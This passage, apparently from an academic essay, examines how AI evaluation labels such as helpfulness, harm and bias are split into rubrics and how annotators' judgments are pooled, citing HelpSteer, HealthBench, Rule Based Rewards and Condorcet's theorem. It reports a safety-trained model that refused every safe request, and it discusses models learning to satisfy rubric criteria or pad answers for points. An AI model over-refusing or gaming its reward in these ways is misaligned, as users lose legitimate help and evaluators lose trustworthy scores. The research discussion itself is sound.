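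The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of a dogma that models must not favour. Under that heading it lists both the distortion of facts about race or sex and the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. An official can check whether a model has misreported a fact, but judging whether an answer that mentions systemic racism is ideological or well informed depends on one's view of the evidence and of the concept, which the order already classes as part of a dogma. Critics therefore say that the order enforces one political outlook in the name of neutrality.

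The order's defenders can reply that a government, like any customer, may specify what it buys, and that the order regulates only government procurement. They can add that the rule against hidden partisan judgments would protect progressives as well as conservatives if applied evenly. This seems right about the general rule, but a vendor who wants to keep a contract will pay attention to the example the order names.

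The two conditions can also conflict. If the best evidence on a question favours one party's position, a truthful answer will look partisan to the other party, and a balanced one will misrepresent the evidence. The order doesn't specify which condition should take priority.

In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to apply the order by asking vendors mainly for documents, such as descriptions of the model and its rules of use, and for a way for users to report answers that break the two conditions. This spares officials from defining a neutral answer, but it leaves much of the definition to the vendors. An agency that receives a score of 95 percent for even-handedness learns how often a model treated opposite requests alike on topics the vendor chose. To learn whether the model's answers were true, the agency would need a separate test, with answers checked by people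 who know the subject.

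## Attempts to split a label into checkable parts

OpenAI's test for political bias replaces the broad question of whether an answer is biased with five narrower ones. Developers have tried the same method on helpfulness, safety and medical advice. They list some parts of the quality they care about, ask a person or a model about each part, and combine the answers with a formula, usually a weighted sum:

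S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the answer for one part, for example 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", and each w is that part's weight. Developers who need a verdict also choose a cut-off and apply the label to everything that scores above it. Developers often call the weighted list of criteria a rubric. On Hare's view, a good enough rubric should give the same verdicts as competent people.

### Five ratings for each answer

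Datasets of preferred answers usually record which answer people chose but not why, so a model trained on them may learn only that people prefer longer answers. To avoid this, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) built NVIDIA's *HelpSteer* dataset, for which about 200 American contractors scored 37,120 chatbot answers from 0 to 4 for overall helpfulness and, separately, for correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

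The four attributes together account for 73.0 percent of the variance in helpfulness. Correctness alone accounts for 72.7 percent (its correlation with helpfulness is 0.8525, which is then squared), so the other three add only about 0.3 percentage points. The high total therefore doesn't show that helpfulness was successfully decomposed.

The guidelines suggest why. To get full marks for correctness, an answer must do everything the prompt requests, leave out no "necessary details" and contain no "misleading" information. An annotator who has judged all of this has largely decided whether the answer helps. The same person also gave all five ratings, and someone who likes an answer may rate it higher on all of them.

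For a second version, *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used about 1,000 annotators and had at least three rate each answer, which let them measure agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large differences between two ratings more than small ones.

| Rating | Correlation with helpfulness | Agreement in the first round | Agreement in the final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | | 0.465 | 0.791 |
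| Correctness | 0.943 | 0.472 | 0.793 |
| Coherence | 0.498 | 0.169 | 0.428 |
| Complexity | 0.181 | 0.293 | 0.427 |
| Verbosity | 0.060 | 0.342 | 0.548 |

Annotators agreed more about whether an answer was helpful than about whether it was wordy, though one would expect the opposite if narrow questions were easier. This pattern is partly an artefact. Nearly every answer was coherent (the average was 3.64 out of 4), and kappa tends to be low when ratings hardly vary. Agreement on helpfulness is also inflated in the final figures, because the researchers discarded answers whose helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. But the qualities ranked in much the same order in the first round.

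Verbosity is also only partly factual, because under the guidelines annotators judge length against what the user expected. Two answers of the same length can therefore get different scores.

To train chatbots, the researchers combined three of the ratings into one "goodness" score:

goodness = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

They chose the weights that best distinguished the better answer from the worse one in RewardBench, a public set of answer pairs in which the makers had already marked a winner. So the weights reproduce other people's overall verdicts, and one of the parts being weighted is the broad rating itself.

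Critics of rubrics worry that a model will learn to satisfy the criteria while its answers get worse. When the researchers used the goodness score as the reward in reinforcement learning, the model improved slightly on a test of conversation (from 7.96 to 8.13 out of 10). But it fell from 0.603 to 0.563 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models avoid common falsehoods, even though correctness had the largest weight in the formula. The researchers also used the same formula with a different training method, which picks the best and worst of ten answers and trains on the contrast between them. The TruthfulQA score then stayed at about 0.63, so the formula is probably not the main cause of the fall. The researchers suspect a shortage of multiple-choice questions in the training prompts.

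### Yes-or-no propositions about refusals

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, describe a method OpenAI developed because annotators with loose instructions fall back on their own ideas. In one experiment, annotators who ranked replies about self-harm favoured those that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no use to somebody in another country. The new method has four steps:

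1. Researchers write a policy that sorts requests into categories and gives each category a response, such as complying, refusing briefly, or declining with sympathy when a user mentions self-harm.
2. They write yes-or-no propositions about replies, for example that a reply includes a short apology, refuses clearly, or criticises the user's morals.
3. A language model estimates the probability that each proposition is true of a given reply.
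4. Software multiplies these probabilities by weights and adds the total to the score from an ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness.

The software adjusts the weights until the total score ranks sample replies in the order the policy requires. If a user asks for malware, for example, a polite refusal should score higher than a preachy one, and both should score higher than a reply that supplies the malware.

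The researchers compared three models, with team members judging the replies without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Replies free of disallowed content | Safe requests the model did not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rule-based model has the best F1 score, 97.1 against 91.7 for the model trained on human safety ratings, but F1 weights the two columns equally. Someone who thinks a percentage point in the first column matters more than about 4.5 points in the second should prefer the model trained on human ratings. The narrow questions produced these figures, but deciding which model is better also requires a judgment about how much each column matters.

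The propositions did not appear to make the model worse in other ways, since its scores on four general benchmarks stayed about the same. The first model trained on human ratings was the clearest case of meeting one criterion and failing at everything else. Its refusals earned it a perfect safety score, but it also refused every safe request in the researchers' test. The annotators had rated too few bad refusals for the reward model to learn that refusing can be a mistake.

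Mu and colleagues also tried setting the weights by hand. The resulting models were safer but refused more legitimate requests, so the choice of weights changed users' experience even though the propositions stayed the same.

These results are good evidence that the method works when a company already knows what it wants. The researchers assume that "relevant stakeholders" have deliberated and agreed on the policy, and they don't study how to design it. As with the three-day limit on fasting plans, somebody makes the main value judgment before the checking starts. Refusals also suit the method unusually well, because almost anyone can tell whether a reply contains an apology. The researchers expect more trouble with tasks such as writing a good essay.

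### Physicians' criteria with points

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, applies the method to a harder subject. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion has positive or negative points, and a grader, usually a language model, decides whether an answer meets it. For the fasting plan, a physician might give 8 points for asking whether the user takes insulin and subtract 6 for providing a schedule without suggesting a check-up. The answer's score is the points it earns as a share of the points available.

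OpenAI also asked physicians to grade answers on 34 narrow criteria that other physicians had written and that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed these 60,896 judgments and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of cases (a case is one criterion applied to one answer). Most cases had two graders, and physicians marked 77 percent of criteria as met. Two people answering at random at that rate would disagree on about 35 percent of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). The physicians therefore achieved a little over a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

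To check whether the evaluative criteria cause the trouble, Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models classify each requirement as factual, procedural or normative (evaluative). By majority vote, 70 percent were normative. But one model classified 71 percent as normative and another 91 percent, and their kappa was only 0.43. The models couldn't sort the requirements reliably, so a project that relies on such sorting would start with a lot of error.

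Physicians disagreed more often on criteria with more normative wording, but the wording explained only about 1 percent of the disagreement. Missing information mattered more, though it too explained only about 3 percent of the variation. When the user's message lacked context or was ambiguous, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. The odds didn't rise when medicine itself had no settled answer. This is encouraging for developers, who can supply missing context more easily than they can settle medical controversies.

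The identity of the physician explained just 2.4 percent of the variation in grades, so disagreement is unlikely to come mainly from some physicians being stricter overall than others. The researchers attribute about 82 percent of the variation to the individual case and conclude that most disagreement is built into the task. That figure overstates the disagreement because it also includes variation that arises when some answers meet a criterion and others don't.

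Some criteria remain thick even after physicians have narrowed them. *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the examples "does not overstate certainty" and "appropriately recommends urgent care", and notes that someone still has to judge whether an answer satisfies them.

Deciding how many points each criterion is worth is a further difficulty. *GAPS* (2025) criticizes HealthBench for giving no transparent reason for weighting one element above another, and proposes deriving criteria automatically from clinical guidelines. Each criterion is then easier to trace to its source, but the committees that write clinical guidelines also have to decide how much risk a given benefit justifies. *WHBench* (2026), a test of answers about women's health, deducts 5 points for failing a safety criterion and 1 for failing a formatting criterion. Nearly everyone would agree that safety should count for more, but it is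 hard to see what evidence could show that 5 is better than 3 or 20.

Designers also choose which criteria to include and how to combine them into a score. In HealthBench an answer gets partial credit for each criterion it meets, whereas *ClinConsensus* uses 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which reused HealthBench's criteria to grade Google's AI-written summaries of medical searches, ran one analysis without any criteria about seeing a doctor. A summary that explains a rash well but never mentions a doctor scores higher without those criteria, and whether it should depends on what one thinks such summaries are for.

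### Training on rubrics

Developers can use rubric scores to train a model as well as to test it. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues had a language model write a rubric for each training question and mark each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. A second model then graded the answers in one of two ways. It either judged each item separately, with a formula adding up the weights, or read the whole rubric and gave the answer one overall mark. The overall mark worked better, so the rubric was apparently more useful as a guide to an overall judgment than as a replacement for one.

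Later systems write or select criteria for each new prompt. *ExecRubrics* observes that most of these systems still add up weighted items that a person or a model must judge.

A model trained this way could learn to pad its answers. Of the HealthBench criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* reused, 70 percent describe content that an answer should include and 30 percent describe content to avoid. A model can therefore gain points by mentioning everything a physician might have listed. A man with chest pain would then have to search a long answer for the advice to call an ambulance, unless a physician had included a criterion that deducts points for length. This prediction is based on the mix of criteria, and the evidence from NVIDIA and OpenAI so far gives it little support.

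### Recording which clause applied

A less laborious way to split a label is to keep the guidelines but change what annotators write down. Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues (2024), in *Let Guidelines Guide You*, point out that annotators who follow written guidelines usually record only the final label, so nobody can tell which clause they relied on, or whether they relied on any. In their method, annotators see a numbered list of clauses, without the final labels, and mark those that fit the item. The researchers then convert clauses into labels with a fixed table, for example by counting any of clauses 1 to 5 as "subjective".

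To test this, four annotators labeled 200 sentences from English news articles, using 12 clauses about whether a sentence is subjective. Two used the ordinary method and two recorded clauses. The table shows their agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does.

| | First 100 sentences | Second 100 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Final label, ordinary method | 0.54 | 0.62 |
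| Final label worked out from clauses | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Clauses themselves | 0.29 | 0.39 |

Annotators agreed less about clauses than about labels, and recording clauses took about 150 minutes per hundred sentences instead of 60. With two annotators per method, the small differences between the first two rows mean little. The gap between labels and clauses is larger, but part of it is expected because there are more ways to disagree about twelve clauses than about two labels. In 66 of the 115 cases where annotators chose different clauses, they still chose the same label.

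Recording the clauses reveals problems that can't be seen from the labels alone. The two annotators who used the ordinary method said they relied on the guidelines less over time and consulted them mainly for hard sentences. Ruggeri and colleagues also trained a model to match online comments to clauses about sexism. It correctly flagged 788 sexist comments but matched 423 of them to the wrong clause, an error that checking only the labels would have missed.

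A platform can also keep its old annotations when its rules change. If it stops treating one kind of joke as a violation, it only has to edit the table that converts clauses into labels. But annotators don't learn which labels their answers produce, and Balagopalan and colleagues found that people mark a feature as present more readily when no rule depends on it. The converted labels may therefore be harsher than the judgments the same people would have made directly.

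### Splitting "harmful" into four parts

Suppose a hospital and a search company both want to decide whether the five-day fasting plan is harmful. They split "harmful" into four parts and ask one panel to score the plan from 0 to 10 on each. Both accept all the scores, combine them with the same formula, and call any result above 5 harmful, but they weight the parts differently.

| Part | Panel's score | Hospital's weight | Hospital's points | Search company's weight | Search company's points |
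|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood that a user comes to harm | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Severity of the harm | 8 | 0.6 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Number of people affected | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Difficulty of finding the plan elsewhere | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | | | 5.6 | | 3.0 |

The hospital labels the plan harmful and the search company doesn't, both for sensible reasons. The hospital will have to treat anyone who collapses, so it cares most about severity. The search company thinks that withholding a plan anyone can find in a minute protects nobody. Further study of fasting would not show which of them is right.

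The cut-off matters as much as the weights. At 6 neither would call the plan harmful, and at 2.5 both would.

The choice of parts also affects the label. Suppose someone at the hospital points out that the plan endangers only the adult who asked for it, and the hospital adds a fifth part, the risk to people who did not choose the plan. The plan scores 0 on this part. If the new part gets a fifth of the weight and the others keep their proportions, the hospital's total drops from 5.6 to about 4.5, and the plan no longer counts as harmful, even though nobody has changed their mind about what fasting does to the body.

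Even adding the scores is questionable. Instructions for steering an asteroid into the Earth would score 0 for likelihood and 10 for everything else, which gives the hospital a total of 8, although nobody could follow them. Multiplying likelihood, severity and number would give 0. But multiplication implies that a tiny chance of a vast disaster can outweigh many ordinary injuries, which some people reject.

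Severity is the one evaluative part of the four. Researchers could replace the scores for likelihood and number with counts, and could measure how long the plan takes to find. But to give severity an 8, the panel had to decide how bad a day of misery is compared with a damaged kidney. Elstein and Hurka call this kind of judgment an embedded evaluation.

### How separabilists and inseparabilists can read the results

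A separabilist can point out that the hospital and the search company can now see from the table that they agree about the medicine and differ over how much it matters that the plan is easy to find. If they had compared only labels, each might have suspected the other of bad medicine. Now they can debate their actual disagreement in public, ask doctors for the likelihoods and citizens for the weights, and recalculate every verdict when the weights change. This advantage doesn't depend on proving that "harmful" means nothing more than the sum of the four parts.

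An inseparabilist will reply that the parts are also evaluative. "Misleading" appears in NVIDIA's definition of correctness, "judgmental" in OpenAI's propositions and "appropriately" in HealthBench, so annotators still have to apply thick concepts, though narrower ones. The separabilist can answer that designers may split these again, and that each split leaves less to disagree about. Whether splitting reduces disagreement seems to depend on the subject. The propositions about refusals became questions that a model could answer with about 94 percent accuracy, but the attempt to split helpfulness produced a correctness rating that was hard to distinguish from helpfulness.

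The inseparabilist's other argument is that no list will match competent use of a shapeless concept. HealthBench gives this some support, since about 85 percent of the criteria that *Does the Citation Matter?* reused from it apply to only one conversation. The physicians wrote a new list for nearly every patient instead of applying one description of good medical advice, and they could do so because they already knew what good advice would be in each case. A defender of Hare could reply that the combined lists are the beginning of a full description, but would have to show that they also work for an unfamiliar kind of patient without a physician's help.

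## Formal models of combining labels that mix fact and value

A team has to combine several people's answers whether it splits a label into parts or leaves it whole. Most teams take a majority vote. The standard defence of majority voting is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of which is correct, and a group decides by majority. The theorem has two conditions:

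1. Competence: every voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is greater than one half.
2. Independence: learning that one voter is right tells you nothing about whether another is.

If both hold, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and the probability approaches 1. With n voters it is

P(majority right) = sum of C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), over every k greater than n/2,

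where k is the number of voters who are right and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. With p = 0.6 and 101 voters, about 61 will be right on average, and the number seldom strays from that by more than 10. A majority needs only 51, so it is right with a probability of about 0.98. If p is 0.4, the same sum gives about 0.02, so pooling makes a group of slightly bad judges almost certain to be wrong.

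Annotators' votes are seldom independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that votes can be correlated even when no voter influences another, because voters share evidence. Suppose annotators check medical claims with the same search engine. For nine claims in ten the top results are sound, and each annotator is right 70 percent of the time. For the tenth the results are misleading, and each is right 30 percent of the time. Each annotator is then right 66 percent of the time overall, and the majority vote of 101 independent annotators with that accuracy would almost always be right. But when the annotators share a search engine, the majority will be right on nearly all of the first group of claims and wrong on nearly all of the second. Its accuracy will be about 90 percent, and hiring more annotators won't help. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a general theorem of this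 kind, in which large groups are fallible but still more accurate than small ones.

Language models used as annotators probably share more errors than human annotators do. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine model judges is equivalent to about two independent votes. Two independent voters who toss a coin when they disagree are exactly as accurate as one voter alone.

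The theorem also requires a correct answer that doesn't depend on who votes, how they deliberate or how the votes are counted. Some evaluative questions may meet this requirement, since moral realists think such questions have answers of this kind and written guidelines can supply one. The theorem can apply even if a society creates its own moral facts, as long as it settled them before the vote. But if "harmful" just means whatever most of the recruited annotators call harmful, the majority cannot be wrong, and the 98 percent accuracy figure does not apply.

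### A threshold model

One annotator's labels do not separate her beliefs about risk from her threshold, and a similar model shows what happens when a team pools the labels of many people. Annotator j marks item i as harmful when

s(i) + e(i, j) > t(j),

where s(i) is the item's true severity, e(i, j) is her error in perceiving it, and t(j) is her threshold. Suppose two panels judge an item with a severity of 5, and everybody on both panels perceives it correctly.

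| | Thresholds | Mark it "harmful" | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panel | 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 2 of 5 | Not harmful |
| Second panel | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 | 3 of 5 | Harmful |

The panels produce opposite labels, although nobody is mistaken about the facts. They share four thresholds, so the label changed because the team recruited someone with a threshold of 2 instead of 8.

A natural response is to recruit more people. Suppose that thresholds in a population follow a bell curve with average m and standard deviation σt, and that errors follow one with average zero and standard deviation σe. The share of people who mark the item as harmful is then

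share = Φ((s − m) / √(σt² + σe²)),

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Let s be 5, σt 1.5 and σe 2, so that the square root is 2.5. In a population with an average threshold of 6, the share is Φ(−0.4), or 34 percent. In one with an average threshold of 4, it is 66 percent.

| Average threshold in the population | Panel of 5 labels the item "harmful" | Panel of 101 labels the item "harmful" |
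|---|---|---|
| 6 | 23% of the time | Less than 0.1% |
| 4 | 77% of the time | More than 99.9% |

The larger panels eliminate the errors, and a second panel of 101 from the same population would almost certainly give the same label as the first. But panels from the two populations now disagree almost every time. With enough annotators, the label depends only on whether the item's severity exceeds the average threshold of the people the team recruits from.

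As with the Bradley–Terry scores, we cannot tell from the percentages alone whether people disagree about a fact or about a value. An analyst who applies Condorcet's theorem will conclude from the first population's labels that "not harmful" is almost certainly correct, and from the second population's labels that "harmful" is.

*The Condorcet jury theorem and voter-specific truth* (List and Spiekermann, 2016) adapts the theorem to this situation by replacing the single truth with one truth for each voter. "Is this item too severe by my standard?" has a correct answer for each annotator, which she may get wrong if she misjudges the item. Majority voting cancels such mistakes and tends to find the answer that is correct for most of the group. This justifies voting on some evaluative questions, but that answer is a fact about the group and can change when new members join. Majority voting also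 ignores how much people care, so somebody with a threshold of 4.9 counts as much as somebody with a threshold of 1.

### What it takes to estimate thresholds

Besides asking annotators how much harm they would accept, a team can ask them to rate the severity of each item and compare the ratings with their labels. If an annotator leaves the label off items she rates 3 and 5 but applies it to items she rates 6 and 8, her threshold is between 5 and 6. The ratings must mean the same thing for every annotator, so the team should include some items with a stated severity, such as a plan that would hospitalize 4 in every 10,000 users.

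Researchers have also estimated strictness without such items. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, 11,143 annotators rated 50,070 comments on ten questions, ranging from whether a comment is disrespectful to whether it calls for genocide. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, describe the statistical model behind it, which comes from a tradition named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch:

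log(p(k) / p(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ(k)

The left side is the log-odds that an annotator chooses answer k, such as "strongly agree", over the next milder answer. A higher value of the comment's hatefulness θ raises the odds, and higher values of the question's difficulty δ, the annotator's threshold α and the step to the stronger answer τ(k) lower them. If θ is 1 and both δ and τ(k) are 0, an annotator with α = −1 chooses the stronger answer 88 percent of the time, and one with α = 2 chooses it 27 percent of the time.

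Annotators can only be compared if their ratings overlap. The scale is based on 70 reference comments in the corpus, each with more than 200 ratings. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) reported a reliability of 94 percent for both the comments' scores and the annotators' strictness. Differences in strictness therefore mostly reflect stable traits of the annotators rather than noise.

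However, the equation contains only the difference θ − α, so adding 1 to both every comment's hatefulness and every annotator's threshold leaves the predictions unchanged. The model can therefore show that one annotator is stricter than another, or that one comment is more hateful than another, but not where "hateful" should begin. α also still mixes how an annotator perceives comments with how much she tolerates.

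Annotators may not even perceive severity on a single shared scale. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, assume that true severity influences every rater but that each perceives it on her own scale. Because nobody can observe true severity, they substitute either the judgments of trained raters who follow guidelines or the collective judgment of the crowd. An annotator's scale for the number of people in hospital can be checked against the actual number, but for the severity of an insult, somebody has to decide which substitute to treat as the truth.

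Even so, the idea that people share an order but not a threshold fits some data well. In *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disabled people, four annotators ranked the categories of harmful prompts almost identically (a correlation of 0.99), while their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4. When they labeled the models' responses harmful or safe, their kappa averaged only 0.31. But each annotator gave the highest ratings to categories close to her own disability, which a single threshold per person cannot explain.

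Sachdeva and Boudol found a similar pattern when nine language models rated comments from the hate speech corpus. A scale built only from the models' answers put the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale (a correlation of 0.916). But a comment had to be much more hateful for the models than for human annotators before they rated it as dehumanising people or calling for violence or genocide. A platform that replaced its annotators with these models would rank comments much as before but could remove fewer of them. The models also agreed well with one another on the question about violence, even though "strongly agree" did not reliably mean more than "agree" in their answers.

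Thresholds may also vary with what an annotator wants to happen to an item. *Who and What?* (2026) found only two annotator characteristics that predicted toxicity ratings in all three of its data splits: how much the annotator minded seeing the item, and how strongly she thought it should be removed. These attitudes may influence the ratings, or the reverse. Either way, a team that wants a description of the item should ask about removal separately, so that annotators can express that view outside the toxicity rating.

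### The discursive dilemma

A team that asks annotators about features can combine their answers in two ways. It can take a majority vote on each feature and then apply the rule, or apply the rule to each annotator's answers and take a majority vote on the verdicts. These methods can give opposite results. Suppose a post breaks a rule if it contains a threat or a slur, and that one annotator finds only a threat, a second finds only a slur, and a third finds neither. The first method finds no violation, because neither feature has a majority. The second method finds a violation, because two of the three annotators reported a feature that breaks the rule.

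| | Contains a threat? | Contains a slur? | Breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second annotator | No | Yes | Yes |
| Third annotator | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

Each annotator's judgments are consistent, but a majority finds a violation while no majority finds either of the features that could make it one. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma and prove that it is not limited to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee consistent collective judgments if it accepts every combination of consistent individual judgments, counts all voters equally, and decides every proposition by the same rule, based only on who accepts it.

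Legal scholars found the problem first, in courts with several judges, and called it the doctrinal paradox. Mongin (2012) insists that the doctrinal paradox differs from the discursive dilemma. In court, the law already fixes how the findings lead to a verdict, whereas in the discursive dilemma the group must also form a judgment about that connection. Annotators who follow a written rule are like the judges, but those who label a post "misleading" without guidelines may also disagree about which features make a post misleading.

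The dilemma can disappear when annotators differ only in strictness. List (2002) showed in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* that majority voting is consistent if the voters can be ordered so that, for every proposition, all who accept it are on one side of all who reject it. Suppose a strict annotator sees a threat and a slur, a moderate one sees only the threat, and a lenient one sees neither. The majority finds a threat, no slur and a violation, which is consistent. The annotators in the table can't be ordered this way because the two who find a violation disagree about what it is.

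If the features are plain facts, there is a strong case for pooling on features. Suppose 101 annotators are independent, and each is right about each feature 70 percent of the time. A majority vote on each feature will almost certainly be right about both, and therefore about the verdict. But if the post contains neither feature, a false alarm on either is enough for an annotator to find a violation, so she reaches the correct verdict only 49 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). A majority vote on verdicts is then right only about 42 percent of the time. Although the annotators are competent about each feature, each is right about this verdict less than half the time, so by Condorcet's theorem adding more of them makes the majority verdict less reliable.

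Pooling verdicts works better when annotators recognise a violation more reliably than they can explain it. Most people will see that the headline about the doctor who died after his vaccination is misleading, but they may give different reasons, and some may mark no feature on the team's list. According to the Stanford entry, the choice therefore depends on which questions the individuals are competent to answer. For thick labels, the list of features may also be incomplete, in which case even perfect answers about the features lead to the wrong verdict.

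Pooling on features can even overturn a unanimous verdict. Under Balagopalan and colleagues' code for school meals, any one of three features is enough to break the code. If three annotators each see a different one of these features in a meal, all three will say that it breaks the code. But each feature has only one vote, so a team that pools on features will pass the meal. That seems wrong if the annotators are the parents whose children will eat it. It is easier to defend if they are inspectors who must give the school a reason, because no single reason is accepted by most of them. Balagopalan and colleagues avoided this result by applying the rule to each annotator's own answers.

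### Weighting annotators by competence

When some annotators are more accurate than others, a simple majority vote ignores the difference. If annotators are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the most accurate rule gives each annotator a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the annotator is right. An annotator who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.41. The stronger annotator therefore outvotes five of the weaker ones, whose weights add up to 2.03.

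To use this rule, a team has to measure p, usually by how often an annotator agrees with the majority or with labels it already trusts. Suppose ten items have severities from 1 to 10, and the trusted labels mark items above a threshold of 4 as harmful. An annotator who perceives every severity correctly but uses a threshold of 8 disagrees with the trusted labels on items 5 to 8, so her measured competence is 60 percent. Another annotator uses the threshold of 4 but misjudges one item in ten, so her measured competence is 90 percent. The rule gives the second annotator more than five times the weight of the first, although only the second makes mistakes about severity.

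Mishra and colleagues suggest measuring how responsive raters are to severity, meaning whether they give higher scores to more severe items, so a rater can be strict or lenient and still do well. They propose using this measure to choose responsive raters from different demographic groups. But it needs a substitute for true severity, either the guidelines or the crowd's scores. Using the guidelines may make raters who reject their priorities look unresponsive, and using the crowd's scores may do the same to raters with unusual priorities.

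Thick concepts make the problem worse. If McDowell's outsider fails because he doesn't see the point of a virtue, a competent annotator must at least understand what the label is for. A team can test this understanding without testing her values, for example by asking her to predict how a community would label new items. A critic of a religious community might predict its use of "chaste" very well. If the team then weighted annotators by how well they predict, the combined labels would accurately describe the community's standard.

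The situation is different if annotators must share the evaluation to apply the word correctly. Only people who value chastity would be competent to judge who is chaste, so weighting by competence would remove the critics before the vote. The result might still be correct about who is chaste, but it would not be evidence that the community is right to value chastity. Critics could also fairly complain that they lost their votes because of a test their opponents designed. The philosopher David Estlund makes a related objection to giving wise citizens more political power. He grants that some people are wiser but denies that anyone can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those who lose power can reasonably object.

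For many labels, factual and evaluative competence occur together. A gay annotator may know from experience that a phrase is a slur and may also tolerate such phrases less. If a team gives his labels more weight because of his factual knowledge, it also gives more weight to his lower tolerance, unless it asks separately what the phrase means and whether it is acceptable.

*Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) applies competence weighting to language models by predicting which models will judge each item reliably and forming a jury from them. In one task, the juries decided whether an answer was supported by its source documents, and they did worse on long and complex answers. Predicting reliability makes sense for a mostly factual task like this. If the label were "harmful", a model's predicted reliability would partly measure how close its threshold for harm is to that of the people who supplied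 the reference labels.

### Fixing a standard, reporting a split or choosing a jury

If majority voting on a mixed label depends on who was recruited, a team has at least three alternatives. Applied to the two five-person panels, they give these results:

| Method | First panel | Second panel | Who decides how much severity is too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the threshold at 4 and pool only severity estimates | Harmful | Harmful | Whoever wrote the standard |
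| Report the split | 40% harmful | 60% harmful | Nobody yet |
| Let a chosen jury decide | Not harmful, if the team chose this panel | Harmful, if the team chose this panel | Whoever chose the jury |

If the severity threshold is fixed first, annotators only have to estimate severity, so epistemic aggregation suits the task. The average of their estimates approaches the true severity as more annotators are added, provided their errors are independent and cancel out. The requirement that errors cancel out is hard to meet, because averaging doesn't remove a bias that most people share, such as a fear of unfamiliar drugs. The method also works only to the extent that annotators can estimate severity without deciding what matters, which is easier for injuries than for insults.

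Reporting the split among annotators' labels preserves the most information, but it doesn't settle what a platform should do with the item, and it still mixes differences in values with ordinary mistakes.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, object that developers need to know who disagrees and why, and not only how many. Their system lets a developer choose whose judgment a classifier should imitate. It works in four steps:

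1. A model learns to predict how each individual annotator in a dataset would rate a new comment. It combines a language model, which represents the comment, with the kind of software that recommends films, which represents the annotator and the groups she belongs to.
2. The developer specifies a jury of, say, twelve seats by characteristics such as gender, race and politics.
3. The software draws annotators who fit the seats, predicts their ratings and averages them.
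4. It repeats the draw 100 times and reports the median jury's result, along with how much the juries varied.

The jury learning model was trained on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five annotators from a pool of 17,280. On new comments, its predictions for individual annotators were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everyone. A version given only the annotators' groups was off by 0.81, so most of the gain came from modeling annotators individually. The standard classifier was least accurate for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

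Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to compose juries, and could analyse 16 of them. The original dataset's annotators were 74 percent White. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Compared with the standard classifier, these juries changed about 14 percent of decisions about whether a comment was toxic, mostly for comments on which annotators had disagreed more than usual.

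This shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new decisions are better, since there is no standard to check them against. The system can also search for the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its decision. For the first five-person panel, replacing one juror would be enough. If a platform published these results, users could see how much a removal depended on the choice of jurors.

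The method leaves open who should choose the jury. Gordon and colleagues admit that a developer who picks racist jurors will get a racist classifier, and that a platform could use a jury to avoid blame for its own policy. They recommend publishing the jury's composition. The same problem arises on a smaller scale whenever one person settles disputes. In DisaBench, a fifth rater decided 143 disputed cases and called 57 of them harmful. The rate of harm was 17.5 percent among the agreed cases and rose to 23.6 percent when the disputed cases were included.

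A simulated jury reproduces its members' mistakes as well as their thresholds. If an annotator habitually misreads a dialect, an accurate model of her will misread it too. In a courtroom, another juror might correct her, but these simulated jurors never talk to each other. A simulated conversation may not be a good substitute for a real one. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) had language models debate 336 utterances on which two experts had first disagreed and later reached a consensus. The debates started from the experts' own labels and reached the experts' consensus in 47.6 percent of cases when the models played personas and 52.1 percent when they did not.

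### The case for an approximate sort

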